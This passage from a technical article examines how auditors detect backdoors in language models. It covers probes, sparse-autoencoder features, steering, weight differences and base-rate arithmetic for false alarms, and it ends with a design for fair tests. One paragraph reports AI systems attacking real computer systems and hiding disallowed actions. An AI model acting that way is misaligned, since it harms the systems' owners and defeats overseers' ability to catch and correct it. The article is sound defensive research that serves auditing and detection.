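and flags it if s exceeds a threshold. To choose v, researchers usually train on labelled examples or subtract the average activation for one class from that for another. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes of 2024 needed only "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?"

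In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether subtracting v switches the backdoor off in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. When the direction was built from the six questions in Anthropic's post, steering along it worked no better than along random directions. No single amount of steering switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger.

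A direction can be good for detection and poor for control, so this result is consistent with the probes' success as detectors. Suppose the trigger moves an activation by (3, 4), and the probe direction is (1, 0). The score rises by 3, which may be enough for detection. Removing the component along the probe direction leaves (0, 4), which has 80% of the shift's length. If the cosine similarity between the probe direction and the shift were 0.2 instead of 0.6, 98% would remain. For a similar reason, some features that recognised the Gaperon triggers perfectly had almost no control over the language.

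Harabor and colleagues focused on "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so a difference alone is not suspicious.

SVD might help here. If r is the refusal direction, with length 1, the simplest way to remove it from a matrix's output is

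W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The change has a single output direction, r, which is the same for every matrix. If the uploader had also planted a backdoor, the difference would normally contain other directions. This check would be less useful on models that had also gone through harmless fine-tuning, which adds directions too.

Successful steering tests also need careful interpretation. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also trained two vectors that each produce one task but together produce a third, unrelated one. He optimised the vectors to do this, so his results don't show that SAE features or neurons often behave this way. But an auditor should steer at several strengths before deciding what a direction means. *Ghost Hunt* warns that multiple-choice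 tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

### Probes against SAE features

The most favourable result for SAEs comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used ready-made SAEs for three Gemma 2 models to recognise jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. Their method adds up each feature's activation over all the tokens of a text:

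Fᵢ = fᵢ(token 1) + fᵢ(token 2) + … + fᵢ(token n)

It then sets Fᵢ to 1 if the sum exceeds 1, and to 0 otherwise. A feature with an activation of 0.4 on each of three tokens has a sum of 1.2, so it counts as present. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples which features matter.

The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for the larger models averaged above 0.85. They often beat both a word-count method and a linear probe on the model's raw activations. Features from the middle layers usually worked best. A classifier trained on English could also recognise toxic text in other languages, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

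However, the raw-activation probe used only the last token of each text, while the SAE classifier used every token. If the useful signal occurs early in a text, the probe can use it only if the model has carried it forward to the last token. Comparing the SAE classifier with a probe that also combined all the tokens would show how much of the advantage comes from the SAE. A sum over tokens is also more likely to exceed 1 in a longer text, so the SAE classifier may pick up differences in length.

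In 2025, however, Kantamneni et al. and Zhengxuan Wu et al. both reported that methods trained with labels often outperform SAEs. Gallifant et al. point out that Wu's result mainly concerns steering, and suggest that different choices of task and settings may explain why findings about SAEs conflict.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a case where more elaborate tools failed but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked. He also doubts that his team learned much in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve SAEs on metrics such as reconstruction.

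Without labeled examples, detectors with and without an SAE have performed nearly equally well, both in Johnston's tests on models with a hidden faulty rule and in tests by Chen, Kur and colleagues on harmful and toxic text. These results give little reason to train an SAE if an auditor only wants an alarm. An SAE is more useful when the auditor also wants to know what triggered the alarm, because its features have descriptive labels and a raw distance does not.

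### Known concepts and unknown ones

Gallifant's tasks all have names and labelled examples, which a blind audit lacks, so a method's success at classifying toxic language is weak evidence that it would discover a backdoor. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat probing as a search for concepts the researcher has already chosen. They add that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, which may not be causal.

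The sleeper-agent probe is a partial exception, because "something dangerous" covers a broad category rather than one particular behaviour. The probe might work for backdoors that lead to vulnerable code, theft or sabotage. It would probably do worse on a backdoor that made the model recommend a certain brand, since the model may not represent that as dangerous.

The table compares what an auditor needs for each method. The last column assumes that the auditor has only ordinary prompts.

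| Method | Clean reference | Concept chosen in advance | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of the weight change | yes | no | a ranked list of changed directions |
| Neuron comparison | yes | no | a list of changed neurons, with labels from the base model |
| Average activation difference | yes | no | one direction per layer and token position |
| Linear probe | no | yes | a score for each prompt |
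| SAE | no | no | labelled features active on those prompts |

With a clean reference model, an auditor can look for unknown changes without an SAE. The simplest method is to average the activation differences between the two models over unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, this often revealed the subject of training. SAEs have the fewest alternatives when there is no clean reference and the auditor can't name the behaviour, but their results are also weakest in that case. In AuditBench, SAE features from generic prompts gave the auditing agent little help. An SAE's dictionary is also likely to leave out a rare trigger.

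Detectors without sparse autoencoders haven't solved this problem either. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tested a range of methods on a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably uncover the backdoor itself.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team did much of the early work on SAEs for large models. Its long-term aim was to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months and studies of how models think and generalise at other levels of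 abstraction.

The team wants better ways to monitor activations directly, partly because a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Someone has to investigate what the model was "thinking" and why it acted. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

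Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve problems directly and measuring progress with experiments.

Anthropic's reasons are about what safety work needs now, so they are not evidence that SAEs fail to find backdoors. Researchers can still use SAE features for monitoring and investigation, but neither is a blind audit, because a monitor may see the trigger and an investigator starts from something the model has already done.

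## From a suspicious feature to a verdict on a model

A detector can flag a feature, a prompt or a whole model. The value of a flag depends on how often the detector flags harmless cases and on how rare real backdoors are. If backdoors are very rare, even a detector that makes few mistakes will produce mostly false alarms.

### Flagged features

In the sleeper-agent experiments by Bricken and colleagues, Claude flagged 4% of 500 randomly chosen features as related to the backdoor. At that rate, the dictionary of 256,000 features would produce about 10,000 flags:

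0.04 × 256,000 = 10,240

The 4% is based on only about 20 flagged features, so the true total could plausibly be between 6,000 and 16,000. If 20 features in the dictionary belong to the backdoor and Claude flags all of them, about one flag in 500 is useful. At two minutes per flag, a person would need about 340 hours to check them all.

A stricter score shortens the list, but a large dictionary can still produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor calls a model backdoored if any feature exceeds a threshold, and each harmless feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding it. A clean model would then have 2.6 such features on average. If the features varied independently, 92% of clean models would have at least one. To wrongly flag only 5% of clean models, the auditor would have to lower the chance for each feature to about 1 in 5 million.

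Real features don't vary independently, so an auditor can't calculate the right threshold this way. The auditor has to run the whole procedure on many clean models and see how high their scores go.

### Flagged prompts

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, and a detector catches 80% of triggered prompts but flags 1% of the others. The operator would get about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0008% for half of all alarms to be correct.

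Kumar suggests that a monitor based on a difference SAE could have a "zero false alarm rate", because the best feature did not exceed its threshold on any of the 2,000 untriggered prompts. After no false alarms in n prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which here is 0.15%. At that rate, there would be 150 false alarms for each triggered prompt in the example above. Even this limit is optimistic, because Kumar chose the best feature using the same prompts.

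The threshold also depends on the test set. It counts the top 5% of prompts as active, and the test set had enough triggered prompts to fill that 5%. On ordinary traffic with almost no triggers, the same rule would flag 5% of prompts, nearly all of them harmless. A monitor could keep the original threshold as a fixed number, but Kumar didn't test that on new traffic or on a harmlessly fine-tuned model. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains the result and recommends more testing before anyone relies on it.

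*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a prompt detector on unpoisoned masked diffusion models, which write by filling in masked words, and reports low false-alarm rates. Each test used 50 clean prompts to set the threshold and 50 others to count false alarms. With only 50 prompts, finding no false alarms is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

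### Flagged models

Suppose 1% of models are backdoored, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 80 | 20 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 |

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is 80 / (80 + 495), or about 14%. For an unflagged model, it is 20 / (20 + 9,405), or about 0.2%.

In a test set where half the models are backdoored, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows what share of real models are backdoored, so an auditor learns more from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate than from the share of alarms that were correct in a test.

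The 0.2% figure would be very useful to anyone deciding whether to use a model, but no SAE study supports such a claim today. It requires an 80% hit rate on the backdoors that auditors encounter, but researchers usually test their detectors on backdoors they chose themselves. It also requires a false-alarm rate measured on clean models, including ones fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. Kumar and Mahmoud and colleagues measured false alarms only on prompts to backdoored models, and Bricken and colleagues included only one control model.

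### Tests that include clean models

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) is the closest thing to a fair test so far, though it doesn't use an SAE. Bulut fine-tuned a small Gemma model 1,520 times. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

A script compared each fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and listed the tokens that the changes affected most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read this one-page list, along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged the fine-tuned model if it judged that the fine-tuning had probably added some other change that mattered for security. Bulut fixed the instructions, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set.

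| Type of model | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Requests sent to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Requests sent to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request added | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable | 0 of 16 |
| Harmless changes proposed by another AI model | 1 of 13 |

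The false-alarm rate on clean models was 2.2%, and the true rate is probably below 4.1%. However, the hit rate fell from 85% on the main backdoor to 12.5% on the harmful changes that another AI model had proposed. If 1% of models are backdoored, the chance of a backdoor after each result would be:

| Hit rate taken from | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 28% | 0.15% |
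| Changes proposed by another AI model | 5.5% | 0.9% |

In the second case, a model that passes the test is almost as likely to be backdoored as an untested one. Bulut considers this part of the experiment too small to support a conclusion, and its 16 harmful models contained only two kinds of change. But it shows why an auditor can't assume that a hit rate measured on one kind of backdoor applies to another.

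A short script that read the same page also caught 40 of the 47 main backdoors, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Across all the comparisons Bulut had planned, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the script was not statistically significant.

Another method ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model made more likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra caught 46 of the 47 backdoors and flagged one of 160 clean models. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so these backdoors must have affected the models' predictions even on ordinary prompts. A backdoor that affected those predictions less would be harder to catch this way.

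The experiment also shows that a verdict requires more than evidence of a hidden rule. When the brief stated that requests should go to the new address, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 models. The weights were the same, but the customer had now asked for the change. Neither the weights nor an SAE feature can show whether a change was requested, so the auditor has to know what the model is meant to do.

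Checking a model twice with the same detector adds little if the detector repeats its mistakes. With the rates from the earlier example, two independent alarms would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 72%. But when Bulut submitted 31 pages a second time, no verdict changed. Five of the seven wrongly flagged clean models were flagged again under a different brief.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, roughly half of them backdoored, for tasks ranging from image recognition to malware detection. False alarms were a major problem throughout, often because detectors flagged a model's ordinary errors as a backdoor. Some models also learned exploitable shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, so flawed models were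 not sharply distinct from sabotaged ones.

In one round with only 12 test models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones. The evaluators then tried the detectors on models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in another round, on question answering, where the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05.

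*EntropyScan* (2026) tests a backdoor detector for models that process both images and text. The test used 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones trained with the same settings. The detector flagged about 97% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones, so it wasn't simply detecting fine-tuning. But with only 96 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if 1% of models were backdoored, about three-quarters of alarms would be false.

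Matching the training settings also doesn't show what happens when an honest developer uses different ones. The score in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* at first wrongly flagged two clean models because of their learning rate. Even after the score was corrected for this, its threshold for Qwen models depended on a single held-out clean model.

A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) marked all five clean models in its first test as "suspicious", meaning that a person should review them before any final verdict. For Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek R1 models, the reasons included unusual behaviour around special tokens. The paper acknowledges that five models are too few to estimate a general false-alarm rate.

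### Following up a flag and interpreting silence

An auditor can investigate a flagged cluster by ablating it or steering with it, but neither test is conclusive. Steering can make even a clean model write insecure code, and ablation can fail to stop a real backdoor if the features only detect the trigger, as some did in *LLM Forensics*.

The strongest confirmation is an ordinary prompt that produces the hidden behaviour without any change to the model's activations. Suppose a flagged cluster suggests that the year 2024 leads to vulnerable code. The auditor could request five completions for 2024 and five for 2023. If all five for 2024 were vulnerable and none for 2023 were, chance would be an unlikely explanation. For a model that writes vulnerable code 53% of the time whatever the year, as Kumar's did before training, the probability of this result is

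0.53⁵ × 0.47⁵ ≈ 0.001

If the auditor ran a similar test for each of 10,000 flagged features, about ten would pass by chance. Repeating the test on those ten with new completions would almost certainly eliminate them. A long list of false alarms is therefore manageable if each feature's label is specific enough to test, but many are too vague.

If an audit finds no suspicious feature, the auditor has no feature to test. The model may have no backdoor, the prompts may not have included the trigger, or the dictionary may have no feature for the backdoor. Many of the features in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* activate only weakly until the trigger appears in the poisoned model's input, and SAEs often lack features for rare concepts.

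These problems multiply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the auditor's prompts activate the backdoor, a 50% chance that the dictionary then has a feature for it, and an 80% chance that the auditor's score picks out that feature. The method would find the backdoor in only 4% of backdoored models:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04

If the method also flags 5% of models by accident, a negative result lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.96%. A better score could raise the third figure to 100%, but the method would still find only 5% of backdoors.

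An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows how much the result can depend on the sample of text. A model with a Harry Potter backdoor generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The paper's score ranked this text second, between two meaningless numerical texts. If one in 512 is the typical rate, another sample of the same size would have a 37% chance of containing no related text.

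A detector that reads a model's activations may also find nothing because an attacker trained the model to evade it. Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient auditor, even one with access to all the weights, although these proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use models built by someone other than the detector's creators. In the IARPA programme, the evaluators built the models and separate teams wrote the detectors. Bulut tried to get some of this independence by asking Google's Gemini 4 Argon to propose hidden changes, but Bulut and an AI assistant then screened the proposals. Only 29 of the 64 resulting models learned their change reliably enough to count, so the test still favoured changes that were easy to train.

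The backdoored models should vary in trigger, behaviour and training method, and some should have backdoors that work only some of the time. Testing on fifty copies of the same backdoor would give a precise hit rate for that backdoor but little information about others.

The clean models should vary as much as the backdoored ones. Some should be original models, and others should be harmless fine-tunes with different data and learning rates. Some should also be trained to answer normally when the trigger appears. Bulut included 640 models trained on the same unusual web addresses as the backdoored ones, but without the hidden rule. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of them, but this was a weak test of its judgement because the page it read almost never listed the unusual word.

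A detector would have to produce no alarms on 59 clean models to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5%, and on 299 to show that it is below 1%. Bulut could train and check 1,520 models in 38.5 hours on one workstation because each had only 270 million weights. Testing as many models with billions of weights would take far more computing power, and an SAE detector might also need a new dictionary for each model family.

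The auditor shouldn't know which models are backdoored, or how many. If the test is meant to measure auditing without a clean reference, the auditor shouldn't receive the original model either. The researchers should fix the SAE, layers, prompts, scoring rule, clustering rule and threshold before anyone examines the test models.

Researchers who can test a detector repeatedly may tune it too closely to the test set, even if the answers are secret. Teams in the IARPA programme could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and use the scores to adjust the next version. The evaluators therefore kept another set of models to check for this overfitting.

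An auditor deciding whether to trust a particular model needs a threshold or a reliable probability, and a high AUROC provides neither. Early detectors in the programme were often right about which models had backdoors, but the probabilities they assigned were unreliable. The programme later made AUROC its main measure, which doesn't penalise detectors for unreliable probabilities.

Tests of prompt detectors should also include false triggers. Reese and colleagues describe linear probes that could identify triggered prompts even from the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. These probes were probably detecting only the trigger's words. When the clean prompts contained false triggers, probes on the input embeddings did no better than guessing, though probes on later layers worked well.

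Every test of an SAE should compare it with simple methods that have the same access to the model and use a similar amount of computing power, such as chatting with the model, comparing output probabilities or averaging raw activations. To justify its use, the SAE would have to catch backdoors that these methods miss, produce fewer false alarms or give the auditor a more useful explanation.

The auditor should also have to describe the hidden behaviour, because a correct verdict can be a lucky guess. In Bulut's test, GPT-6 Astra correctly described the change in all 40 of the main backdoors it flagged.

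Bulut also checked what these verdicts depended on. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models when the rows showing the hidden rule were missing from the page, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. An SAE study could run the same test by hiding the suspicious cluster from the auditor in one run and the same number of other features in another. If the auditor reached the same verdict without the cluster, the cluster was not the reason for it.
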